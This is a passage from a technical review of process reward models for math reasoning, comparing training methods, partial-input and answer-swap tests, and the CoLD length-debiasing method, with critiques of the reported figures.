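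On hard problems, a drop in score from one step to the next is more informative than the score itself. If every valid step leaves the chance of success near 0.2, a rule that flags scores below 0.5 flags all of them, while a rule that flags drops flags none.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a model whose scores can be compared in this way. The method, temporally coherent reward modeling, starts with an ordinary reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to give the better one a higher score at its last token. Its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Halfway through the responses, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B preferred the better one only 51.1% of the time. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual pairwise loss, applied to both responses:

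$$L = L_{\text{pair}} + 0.01\sum_k (r_k - \bar r_K)^2 + 0.1\sum_k (r_{k-1} - \bar r_k)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the score after token $k$, $r_K$ is the final score, and a bar marks a value that training holds fixed as a target. One penalty pulls every score towards the final score, and the other pulls each score towards the next one. At the minimum of either penalty, each score equals the average final score over the possible continuations. Accuracy halfway through a response rose to 84.7%, and accuracy on complete responses hardly changed.

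For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a version on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers. The test compared the scores at the end of consecutive steps, using the rule and threshold that worked best on GSM8K. The model's average F1 was 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier model of the same size trained only on outcomes. The Qwen team's 7B model, trained on filtered step labels, reached 73.5.

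The training target is the model's own final score, which may be wrong. If that score is affected by length or style, the model will learn to predict that effect in its earlier scores. Nikulkov also found that the scores are only approximately averages over continuations, because the remaining errors correlate with the current score.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie step scores to the outcome through conditional probabilities. Their model predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step did. From this they compute

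$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the probability that the solution is still sound after step $t$ and $r_t$ is the step's reward. With $h$ at 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10, $S$ goes from 0.95 to 0.38 to 0.34. The rewards add up to $\log S_T$, where $S_T$ is the predicted probability that the final answer is right.

The training data are Math-Shepherd solutions with Monte Carlo labels. For a solution with a right answer, the loss is $-\log S_T$. For one with a wrong answer, whose first wrong step is $z$, the loss is

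$$-\log(1-S_T) - \log\Big[h_z\prod_{t<z}(1-h_t)\Big]$$

The second term teaches the model where the error is.

The loss for solutions with right answers is $-\sum_t \log(1-h_t)$, which is also the loss for marking every step as correct. It would therefore train the model to mark the false statement in solution B as correct. $S_t$ also can't increase from one step to the next, so if the model gave that statement an $h$ of 0.9, $S_t$ for the finished solution could be at most 0.1, even though its answer is right.

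$S_t$ behaves more like a step checker whose final output is trained to match the outcome. Before the last step, it isn't the probability of success, because it starts at 1 however hard the problem is and leaves out errors still to come. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explicitly adopts the same one-way rule, under which a partial solution that contains an error stays wrong whatever follows. It labels partial solutions instead of isolated steps.

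Zhang, Shan and colleagues report no ProcessBench score. In Best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, their model was slightly worse than an ordinary PRM with eight candidates (53.0% against 54.2%) and slightly better with 128 (56.6% against 54.6%). The difference was larger in reinforcement learning without answer checking, where the trained solver reached 77.8% on the same problems with their model and 71.6% with the ordinary PRM. The ordinary PRM had encouraged long, repetitive text. Their model's reward is never above zero, so extra steps can't increase the total. That property isn't enough by itself, because taking logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores also keeps rewards at or below zero, but responses became very short and accuracy was 71.4%.

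Another of their experiments suggests that the link to the outcome contributes less than the name implies. When they left out the term that locates the error, Best-of-128 accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the 44.8% for a majority vote. Restoring it for a tenth of the data brought accuracy to 47.6%. The error locations come from Monte Carlo completions, so they still depend on final answers, but they also give the model information about individual steps, which the verdict on the whole solution does not.

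### Errors that later steps repair

The break and repair estimates in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allow for recovery. If $\alpha_t$ is the probability that step $t$ breaks valid reasoning and $\beta_t$ the probability that it repairs an earlier error, the probability that the reasoning is currently valid is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

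Suppose solution B's first step is certainly valid and its second has a break probability of 0.9, so $p_2$ is 0.10. If the third step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, $p_3$ is 0.905. The finished solution therefore gets a high score even though the model flagged the false statement.

The model is trained with cross-entropy on two kinds of labels. Human labels from a fifth of PRM800K supervise $p_t$ at every labelled step, while outcome labels on three times as many solutions supervise only the final $p_T$. The experiment compared this model with several others, all of which, except the Qwen team's, were built on the same 4B language model. The search column averages results over two test sets and three search widths. In the reinforcement learning runs, the PRM contributed only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong.

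| Model | ProcessBench F1 | Search accuracy (%) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step classifier, human labels | 56.6 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Value model, outcome labels | 37.6 | 68.8 | 62.9 |
| Step classifier, with outcome labels at the last step | 61.5 | 68.9 | 63.1 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling, with added outcome labels | 46.3 | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 65.8 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
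| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.5 | 66.3 | 63.3 |

The value model has a much lower F1 than the step classifier but beats it by 12 points in search. This suggests that search needs a measure of something other than step correctness, but the two models were trained on different solutions as well as different labels. The Qwen team's step checker, which had much more training data, comes within 3 points of the value model in search. Reinforcement learning with answer checking alone reached 63.0%, so most of these models added little or made results worse.

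Adding outcome labels only at the last step raises the classifier's F1 from 56.6 to 61.5, about half the improvement from reasoning state propagation. The labels are most reliable at that step because the answer is visible there.

The evidence that the model tracks repairs is mixed. Removing the repair probability lowers performance by 3.3 points in search but only 1.3 on ProcessBench. The previous state also has little influence on the next one. Its weight in the formula, $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$, has a median of 0.09, so a change of 0.5 in one score typically changes the next by less than 0.05. Much of the time, the model in effect scores each partial solution independently of the previous score, as an ordinary classifier does.

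### Labels from contrastive mutual information

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, change the labels instead of the model. They measure how much a step shifts a language model's belief towards the right answer $A$ and away from $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$\ell_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)}$$

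where $q$ is the question and $s_i$ the step. They use four wrong answers, rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1, and train a PRM on them with cross-entropy. The method needs no sampled completions for each step, which cuts labelling time by 84%.

Suppose a step doubles the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20 and halves that of each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.025. Its label before rescaling is $2\log 2$, or 1.39. A phrase that only announces an answer might double all the probabilities, which would make its label 0. Without the wrong-answer term, the phrase's label would be 0.69. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, PRMs trained on the right-answer term alone ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 76.5% for PRMs trained on the full label.

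The full label gave an average F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench and a score of 58.8 on PRMBench, a test built by writing errors into correct solutions. Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions gave 27.7 and 38.8. Labels that added Setlur and colleagues' progress term gave 36.6 and 49.6, so on ProcessBench the full label's main advantage over them was that it needed less computation. Combining Monte Carlo and contrastive labels gave 36.8 and 60.7.

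These labels still depend on the known answer. In the pen solution with two cancelling errors, "25 − 9 = 15" contains the right answer, so it could get a high label even though it uses a false product.

### What the choice depends on

Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team reply that a step is already correct or incorrect when it is written, so its correctness shouldn't depend on what comes next. For example, the step "So 53 numbers qualify" is false no matter which model continues the solution, but the chance of reaching the correct final answer from it might be 0.58 with a strong model and 0.10 with a weak one.

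Setlur and colleagues accept that the score depends on the completer and make use of it. An extremely capable completer succeeds from almost any step, and a very weak one fails from almost every step, so neither shows which steps make progress. Measuring progress with the solver being trained adds nothing to the ordinary outcome reward. They therefore use a different completer whose success varies with the solver's steps. This is reasonable for a training tool, but the score does not measure whether a step is correct, because correctness does not depend on the completer.

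Step correctness is hard to judge after an error. In solution A, the arithmetic in "33 + 20 − 7 = 46" is correct, but it uses a wrong number. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) calls correctness ambiguous at that point and aims only to find the first error. Its PRM learns from the probabilities a language model assigns to steps being correct, without step labels or known answers. Used as a reward, the PRM made one small solver 4% more accurate than training on checked answers did. Reinforcement learning can therefore benefit from a score that was never trained to predict whether the final answer is right.

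The appropriate quantity depends on the use:

| Use | Quantity needed |
|---|---|
| Choosing which partial solution to continue | Chance of success with the solver that will continue it |
| Rewarding a step in training for right answers | Change in the chance of success |
| Choosing among finished solutions when only the answer matters | Probability that the answer is right |
| Showing a student or reviewer where a solution goes wrong | Step validity |
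| Selecting sound solutions as training examples | Validity of every step |

### Telling a value model from a shortcut learner

A low ProcessBench score doesn't show that a value model is bad, since the model may be right to ignore a recoverable error. To test its predictions directly, researchers can complete many partial solutions afresh and check whether those scored 0.6 succeed about 60% of the time. They also have to compare partial solutions to the same problem, because a model that recognised only each problem's difficulty could look well calibrated by giving every step the solver's average success rate on that problem. Nikulkov's checks don't show whether the predictions are accurate, because they compare the scores with the model's own final score, not with the true answer.

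Label-preserving edits to an unfinished solution are a conclusive test only if the success rate is measured again with new completions. If an added remark leaves the measured success rate at 0.6 but raises the score to 0.8, the model has responded to a shortcut cue. If the remark confuses the solver and lowers its success rate, a lower score is correct.

Finished solutions are easier to test because nothing remains to complete. Rewording the steps doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so any change in score makes the prediction more or less accurate without a valid reason.

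## Removing the question, the steps or everything but the answer

Another way to find out what a score depends on is to delete part of the input and measure how much the score changes. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four reward models: the 1.5B and 7B versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and an 8B PRM and an 8B ORM from the RLHFlow project. They concluded that the scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and much less on the problem statement.

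The experiments used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution. This suits the Skywork models, which *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes as estimating the chance of success at each step. It also limits the experiments, which did not examine the scores of earlier steps.

### Six edits and the change in score

For the pen problem from the first section, the edits would look like this:

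| Edit | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|
| Question removed | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15; the answer is 15 |
| Question swapped | A question about a train journey, then the pen solution |
| Numbers changed | The pen question with packs of 7, then the original solution |
| First half removed | The question, then: 24 − 9 = 15; the answer is 15 |
| Second half removed | The question, then: 4 × 6 = 24 |
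| Only the answer box left | The question, then: 15 |

Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question from a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. They scored each solution with Skywork 1.5B before and after each edit and recorded the absolute change, $|r - r^*|$, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ the new one. They plotted the distributions of these changes for four problem sets without giving averages, so the results show which edits changed the scores more, but not exactly how much more.

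Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half. Leaving only the answer box changed them most, particularly on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and OlympiadBench. Of the three edits to the question, changing its numbers changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, and swapping the question had a moderate effect.

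A model that scored only the answer would give a bare "15" the same score as a full solution ending in 15. Skywork 1.5B's scores changed a great deal when only the answer was left, so it uses more than the answer. How much the answer matters when the steps are also present remains unknown. A bare answer box is also unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's output on such an input may be close to arbitrary. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) raises this objection to partial inputs in general, because the output may reflect either what the model normally relies on or only how it behaves on unfamiliar data.

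The large effect of removing the second half is also unsurprising. A good value model might score a solution 0.60 halfway through and 0.98 at the end, so removing the second half would lower the score by 0.38 even though both estimates were accurate.

The absolute change also doesn't show whether the score rose or fell. An edit that lowers a correct solution's score from 0.9 to 0.5 counts the same as one that raises a wrong solution's score from 0.1 to 0.5. When the question's numbers change, the old solution no longer fits and its score should fall. Tiwari and colleagues later recorded the direction. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, changing the numbers lowered the score by 0.85 on average, while removing the question lowered it by 0.07.

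### Rankings and Best-of-N

If an edit lowers every score by the same amount, the best candidate stays the best. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the order of the candidates before and after each edit, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in the rank of candidate $i$. With four candidates, an edit that only exchanges the top two gives $\rho = 0.8$, and an edit that leaves the order alone gives 1.

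They ran this test on MATH500 and OlympiadBench with 4 to 32 candidates per question, this time generated by a 7B math model. Removing the question preserved the order of the candidates best, however many there were. Removing the first half of the steps disturbed the order much more, and swapping the question also had a noticeable effect. But the 7B model gets about 83% of MATH500 right, so most candidates are correct on many of those problems, and reordering the correct ones doesn't lower accuracy.

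Best-of-N directly measures the loss in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The Skywork models selected from 16 solutions by the 7B math model, and the RLHFlow models selected from 8 solutions by Llama 3.2 1B, a much weaker solver.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | RLHFlow PRM | RLHFlow ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
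| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Second half removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

Two of the Skywork 7B figures differ from the published averages. Those averages are 64.5 with the second half removed and 64.7 with the question swapped, but the published results on the four test sets average 65.5 and 64.5.

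With its full input, Skywork 1.5B improves average accuracy by only 2.1 points over no selection. Removing the question reduces that gain by 0.4 points, and removing the first half of the steps reduces it by 1.0. These differences are hard to interpret because a rough calculation from the sizes of the test sets puts the standard error of each average at about one point, although comparisons on the same problems are somewhat more precise. Without the question, accuracy rose slightly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The largest loss was on Minerva Math, from 38.6% to 37.1%, which is four problems out of 272. Xu and colleagues write that swapping the question lowered accuracy the most, but for Skywork 1.5B removing the second half of the steps lowered it more.

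The RLHFlow results are better evidence because the gains with the full input are larger, at 8.2 points for the PRM and 10.4 for the ORM. Removing the question reduces these gains by 1.9 and 3.0 points, roughly a quarter in each case. This reduction is hardly negligible, though Xu and colleagues call it minor.

Removing the second half of a solution usually removes its answer too, yet in the same columns the RLHFlow ORM kept three quarters of its gain and the PRM kept 60%. Even an ORM, whose training labels depend only on the final answer, could therefore choose fairly well among solutions whose answers it didn't receive. This fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that their ORMs agreed closely with human step labels.

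Skywork 1.5B lost nearly all of its small gain when the second half was missing, possibly because the 1B solver often goes wrong early, while the stronger solver's mistakes come later or are harder to detect halfway through. Xu and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't run Best-of-N with the answer box alone, which would have shown how well these models choose among answers without seeing any working.

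### Consistency and the question

Xu and colleagues use "consistency" to mean both whether the steps fit together and whether the solution fits the question. Swapping the question separates the two, because the solution is unchanged and a score based only on how well its steps fit together would stay the same. After the swap, the RLHFlow models' choices became slightly worse than no selection, so these models clearly use the question when they have one.

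After the swap, every candidate answers the wrong question, so even a perfect checker would give them all low scores and choose among them arbitrarily. Its expected accuracy would be the accuracy without selection, and three of the four models come close to that. Skywork 1.5B keeps about half of its gain from selection, which is weak evidence that its ranking depends partly on the solution alone.

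Removing the question is a different matter, because a solution usually repeats much of it. "4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15" contains all three numbers from the pen problem and shows what the solver did with them. Xu and colleagues define the ideal reward as the probability that a solution $y$ is correct given the question $x$. If a reader can work out $x$ from $y$, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, y) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid y)$$

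and even a perfect reward model would lose little without the question. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that the models fail to understand problems.

A process reward model needs the question to detect that the solver has misread it. The arithmetic in "4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 9 = 33" is correct, and the solution is wrong only because Maya gives the 9 pens away. Xu and colleagues average over misreadings and calculation slips, so a serious weakness on misreadings could go unnoticed if most errors are slips. A sharper experiment would separate the two and check whether removing the question raises the scores of the misreadings.

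Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether natural language inference models use the context when deciding whether a hypothesis follows from it. Models given only part of this input can often predict the label. Srikanth and Rudinger took examples where this was possible and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models given the full input used the new context, even against strong cues in the rest of the input. Changing the numbers in a mathematics question is the same kind of edit, and its large effect on Skywork 1.5B suggests that this model also uses the question.

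The title claims more than the experiments support, but they do support the conclusion that these models can often reproduce their ranking without the question. That would worry a developer whose solver tends to answer a slightly different problem from the one it received.

### Replacing only the answer

Xu and colleagues never changed the answer while leaving the steps intact. Such a swap produces a complete solution of normal length, so it avoids much of the trouble with a bare answer box. It is most informative in both directions, because different kinds of scorer then respond differently at the last step:

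| What the score tracks | Right answer replaced with a wrong one | Wrong answer replaced with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | Falls | Rises |
| Whether the answer agrees with the steps | Falls | Falls |
| Whether all the reasoning so far is valid | Falls | Stays low |

Changing the final answer in "4 × 6 = 25; 25 − 9 = 16; the answer is 16" to the correct value, 15, helps tell the three scores apart, because only a score that tracks the correctness of the answer should rise. That rise would be right for a value model but a fault in a step checker. Changing "the answer is 15" to "the answer is 14" after valid working doesn't separate the scores, because all three fall.

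No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a PRM. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ran one in both directions on reward models that score whole solutions and were trained on pairs of solutions, one preferred to the other. For each direction, they sampled 100 pairs from each of seven mathematics datasets and replaced only the final boxed answer.

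| Reward model | Share that fell, right to wrong (%) | Share that rose, wrong to right (%) | Mean change, right to wrong | Mean change, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 86.1 | 86.6 | −0.76 | +0.77 |
| GoalRM | 70.1 | 70.9 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| Standard | 65.0 | 63.7 | −0.48 | +0.51 |
| InfoRM | 29.1 | 27.6 | −0.25 | +0.26 |

CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' own model, splits the internal representation of a solution into two parts. It bases the reward on one part and is trained to remove anything that predicts the reward from the other. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also try to filter out irrelevant features. The mean changes are hard to compare between models because the rewards have no fixed scale, but the shares can be compared.

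The two directions together allow a rough estimate of what caused the changes. Let $a$ be the effect of having a right answer instead of a wrong one, and $c$ the penalty for an answer that contradicts the steps. If the effects simply add up, and if the original answers agreed with their steps, the mean changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{right to wrong}} = -a - c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong to right}} = a - c$$

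For the standard model, this gives $a = 0.495$ and $c = -0.015$. For the other three, $c$ is −0.005. On this estimate, the models respond to whether the answer is right and hardly at all to whether it follows from the working. The estimate could be too low, because some wrong solutions calculate the right value and then state another one. Correcting the answer in those solutions removes a contradiction, which would hide part of the penalty.

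Yang and colleagues count a larger response as better because they think the final answer should determine the reward. But the standard model's score did not fall in about a third of the cases where a right answer became wrong. Memorisation may also have affected the results. The models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers had tuned it on GSM8K and MATH, two of the seven datasets, so they might recognise some answers without using the steps. This concern predates current PRMs. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) found that a verifier with a score at every token eventually beat one with a single score per solution. It suggested that scoring throughout encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of "merely memorizing the correct final answer". If that is right, a PRM might respond less to a swapped answer than Yang and colleagues' models did.

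*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compares the effect of a wrong answer with that of a change in style, which Yang and colleagues' test does not do. It uses a fixed rule to make 100 correct responses incorrect in each of three domains. For GSM8K and for multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, the rule replaces only the final answer. A separate edit changes the style by adding one fixed line at the start. The wrong answer lowered the learned reward by more than the added line changed it, and the correct version had the highest reward in at least 91.5% of comparisons in every domain. But the test only replaces right answers with wrong ones, and the paper acknowledges that the model may have been responding to the contradiction between the answer and its derivation.

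A third design leaves the whole solution untouched. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests language models prompted to look for errors in 237 solutions to physics questions. In one experiment, seven of these models also received an answer presented as certified, which either agreed or disagreed with the solution's conclusion. Certifying a wrong conclusion lowered the rate at which they flagged the solution by 0.659, and contradicting a correct one raised it by 0.580. The reasoning was identical each time, so only the certified answer can explain the difference. A PRM normally receives no reference answer, so this design does not transfer to it directly.

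Other edited datasets can't fill the gap, because they change the steps and the answer together. In *EST-PRM*, for example, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert an error in the middle of correct solutions. In the sample they checked by hand, every valid case also ended in a different answer, so a drop in score could come from either change.

An answer swap on a PRM would take little compute. In a left-to-right model, the scores before the answer cannot change, so only the step that contains the answer needs scoring again. The test would also need a comparison edit that keeps the answer's value, such as writing "15" as "15.0", to measure how much the score moves when only the answer's appearance changes.

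## Step length: the CoLD experiments

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a label-preserving edit that changes much more than the appearance of the answer. (This is a different team from the one behind ProcessBench.) They made every step of a solution longer while trying to keep its meaning, and found that the longer versions got higher scores. They call this effect length bias, and their method for removing it is Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing (CoLD).

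### Two ways to lengthen a step

For the second step of the pen solution, the edits would look like this:

| Version | Step |
|---|---|
| Original | 24 − 9 = 15 |
| Duplicated | 24 − 9 = 15. 24 − 9 = 15 |
| Rewritten | Maya has 24 pens and gives away 9, so 24 − 9 = 15 pens are left |

Zheng and colleagues produced the wordier versions by prompting the language model DeepSeek-V3 to expand each step slightly, keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes uncorrected. They checked 300 rewritten passages by hand and judged that 95.3% kept the original meaning.

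Duplication isolates the effect of length better than rewriting because it adds no information. A rewrite can make a step easier to check, as in the pen example, where the longer version explains why the solver subtracts 9. A step checker might reasonably be more confident in that version. Zheng and colleagues plotted their main comparison for the rewrites and did not report an average increase, so it is unclear how large the effect is or how much of it would remain with duplication alone.

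Because the edit lengthens all the steps, it doesn't isolate the effect of any one step's length. In a left-to-right PRM, the third step's score could rise because the first two steps are clearer. The plots also don't separate correct steps from incorrect ones, although a higher score does harm mainly when the step is incorrect. In a later benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, added verbosity barely changed the scores of the PRMs tested.

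### Two paths from step to score

Zheng and colleagues explain the effect with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one quantity directly affects another. Two paths lead from a step's text to its score:

- step → correctness → score
- step → length → score

The graph also includes other influences on the score, such as fluency, which they consider minor. An ideal step checker would use only the path through correctness. To remove the other path, they want to compute

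$$P(c, \ell) - P(c^*, \ell)$$

where $P(c,\ell)$ is the score of a step with correctness $c$ and length $\ell$, and $P(c^*,\ell)$ is the score that a step of the same length would get if it carried no information about correctness. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so CoLD approximates it.

The graph has no arrow between length and correctness, but Zheng and colleagues note that the two may be related, because extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. If so, lower scores for such steps would be partly justified.

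Human labels suggest that step length is only weakly related to correctness. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) grouped 594,690 steps from PRM800K by length. Annotators had marked 90.4% of the steps under 50 characters as correct, compared with 91.7% of those with 50 to 100 characters and 92.1% of those with 200 to 500. Only 188 steps were longer than 500 characters, and they were marked correct less often. The slightly higher error rate of very short steps could justify only a small preference for longer ones.

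These figures also make the origin of the bias harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues argue that the training labels favour verbosity, but they trained their main PRM on PRM800K, where step length predicts the label poorly. The preference might come from the PRM's base language model, or from a stronger relation between length and label among steps of the same kind, which the overall percentages would not show.

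### The three corrections

**Length penalty.** The simplest correction subtracts an amount proportional to the number of tokens $\ell$ in the step:

$$r - \alpha \ell$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.0001, so an extra 100 tokens lower the score by 0.01.

**Bias estimator.** A second, much smaller language model with 0.5 billion parameters estimates how much of the score comes from length. To stop it from judging the reasoning, Zheng and colleagues scramble its input by shifting each token's vocabulary ID by a random amount of up to five places. This changes roughly nine in ten tokens but keeps their count. The loss $-\lambda_b\rho_b^2$ trains the estimator to produce a high correlation $\rho_b$ between its output $b$ and the step's length.

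Zheng and colleagues intend the estimator to detect redundant phrasing as well as length. But this scrambling leaves little of the phrasing to detect, so the estimator probably learns a curve that relates score to length. The scrambling raised average accuracy in the main test from 59.3% to 61.5%.

**Joint training.** A developer can train the estimator alone and leave an existing PRM unchanged. In the full method, both models train together on the loss

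$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\,\rho_r^2 - 0.5\,\rho_b^2$$

where $\rho_r$ is the correlation between the PRM's score $r$ and the step's length. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is a cross-entropy loss that compares the step labels with the product $r\,\sigma(b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes $b$ into the range from 0 to 1. The product can fit labels that favour long steps, while the two correlation terms push that preference out of the PRM and into the estimator.

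The formula computes the correlation across correct and incorrect steps together. If longer steps are correct more often, pushing $\rho_r$ towards zero discards some useful information, though probably not much, given the PRM800K figures.

When the trained models score a new step, they combine the estimator and the penalty:

$$r^* = \sigma(b)\,(r - c) - \alpha \ell$$

If the setting $c$ is above 1, $r - c$ is always negative, so a larger bias estimate lowers the result. If $c$ is 0.7, a larger estimate raises the result of any step that scores above 0.7. The invented example below shows both cases.

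| | $r$ | $\sigma(b)$ | Tokens | $r^*$ with $c = 1.1$ | $r^*$ with $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step | 0.85 | 0.25 | 20 | −0.0645 | 0.0355 |
| Longer copy | 0.90 | 0.33 | 40 | −0.0700 | 0.0620 |

The original ranks above its longer copy when $c$ is 1.1, but the copy still ranks higher when $c$ is 0.7. Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.1 as a good general setting, though 0.7 gave the best accuracy for one of their three main solvers. If the estimate rises with length, as intended, the estimator in that case favoured long steps that the PRM already scored highly.

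### Choosing among originals and padded copies

The main test is a Best-of-16 with a specially built pool. Each problem has eight original solutions, collected by Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, and eight lengthened ones. The problems come from MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. The PRM is a 7B model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, and a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores. With solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the results were:

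| Corrections | MATH500 (%) | GSM-Plus (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Average length chosen (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 440 |
| Penalty | 44.8 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 398 |
| Estimator | 44.8 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 414 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0 | 72.1 | 60.1 | 315 |
| Estimator with joint training | 48.2 | 73.2 | 60.7 | 366 |
| All three | 49.2 | 73.8 | 61.5 | 258 |

(The paper's ablation gives 43.2 for the penalty on MATH500, but its main results give 44.8, which matches the published average.)

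The full method raised average accuracy by 3.6 points and cut the chosen length by 41%. The penalty and the estimator each added 0.3 points alone but 2.2 together, and it isn't clear why. Adding joint training to the estimator raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Joint training retrains the PRM, so some of that gain could be ordinary variation between training runs.

Removing the penalty from the full method lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points but adds 108 tokens to the average choice. Even a penalty ten times weaker, which takes off 0.001 per 100 tokens, reduces the average length from 366 to 281. A penalty this small can only decide between candidates with almost equal scores. The drop in length is therefore what one would expect if joint training had given originals and their longer copies nearly the same score. Zheng and colleagues' plots of the corrected scores also show the two groups much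 closer together.

### What the padded pool can measure

A faithful padded copy of a solution has the same answer as the original. If padding raised every solution's score by 0.05, the PRM would choose the padded copy of the solution it would have chosen anyway, so the chosen length would rise and accuracy would stay the same. Length bias lowers accuracy only when padding raises a wrong solution's score above a right one's.

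The fall in chosen length is therefore weak evidence of better judgment. Half the pool is padded by design, so any rule that breaks near ties in favour of the shorter candidate will usually pick an unpadded original. Too strong a preference for brevity also lowers accuracy. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a 50-token step has 5 subtracted from a score that ranges from 0 to 1, so the PRM's own score has little effect and the selected solution is usually the one whose longest step is shortest. At this setting, the selected solutions averaged 200 tokens and accuracy was 53.7%, below that of the uncorrected PRM.

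The accuracy gain on MATH500, 4.4 points or 22 of 500 problems, is more informative. The main results don't include the comparison needed to determine how much of this difference was originally lost to padding, which is the uncorrected PRM's accuracy on the eight originals alone and then with the copies added. Other differences between PRMs can matter more than padding. On solutions to MATH500 by the same Llama model, without padded copies, Li and Li raised accuracy from 39.8% to 51.4% by replacing the usual classification loss with one that ranks steps.

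### Other solvers and existing PRMs

Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with two weaker solvers and with three existing PRMs. They added the estimator and the penalty to each PRM without retraining it. Each cell gives average accuracy before and after correction.

| PRM | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLD team's PRM, all three corrections | 57.9 → 61.5 | 48.2 → 49.3 | 44.8 → 45.9 |
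| CoLD team's PRM, no joint training | 57.9 → 60.1 | 48.2 → 49.2 | 44.8 → 45.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM | 59.4 → 59.9 | 46.3 → 46.5 | 43.9 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 59.5 → 61.7 | 49.6 → 51.0 | 45.5 → 46.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.3 → 62.2 | 54.3 → 53.4 | 45.8 → 46.3 |

The average length of the chosen solutions fell in every case. Accuracy usually rose, but the gains for Math-Shepherd-PRM were at most half a point, and EurusPRM got worse on MetaMath's solutions.

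If the correction works by removing a preference for length, as the team proposes, it should help most where that preference is strongest. The gains on Llama's solutions support this explanation. Without joint training, the two PRMs that originally chose the longest solutions, at about 440 tokens, each gained 2.2 points. EurusPRM, at 427 tokens, gained 0.9. Math-Shepherd-PRM, at 364, gained 0.5 and may have had little preference for length to correct. The pattern is broadly the same for the other two solvers.

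The gains with the two weaker solvers are fragile. The chosen $\alpha$ is the best of five values tested on the same problems. With an $\alpha$ ten times larger or smaller, accuracy is 47.9% or 48.1% for MetaMath and 44.4% or 44.9% for MuggleMath, about the same as with the uncorrected PRM. For Llama, both of these values still give 60.6%, so that gain is more robust.

The MetaMath ablation also overstates the method's gain. It lists an average of 44.9% for the uncorrected PRM, but the main results give 48.2%. The lower figure seems to be a copying error, since the MATH500 result and length listed with it are MuggleMath's. Using 48.2% reduces the gain from 4.4 points to 1.1.

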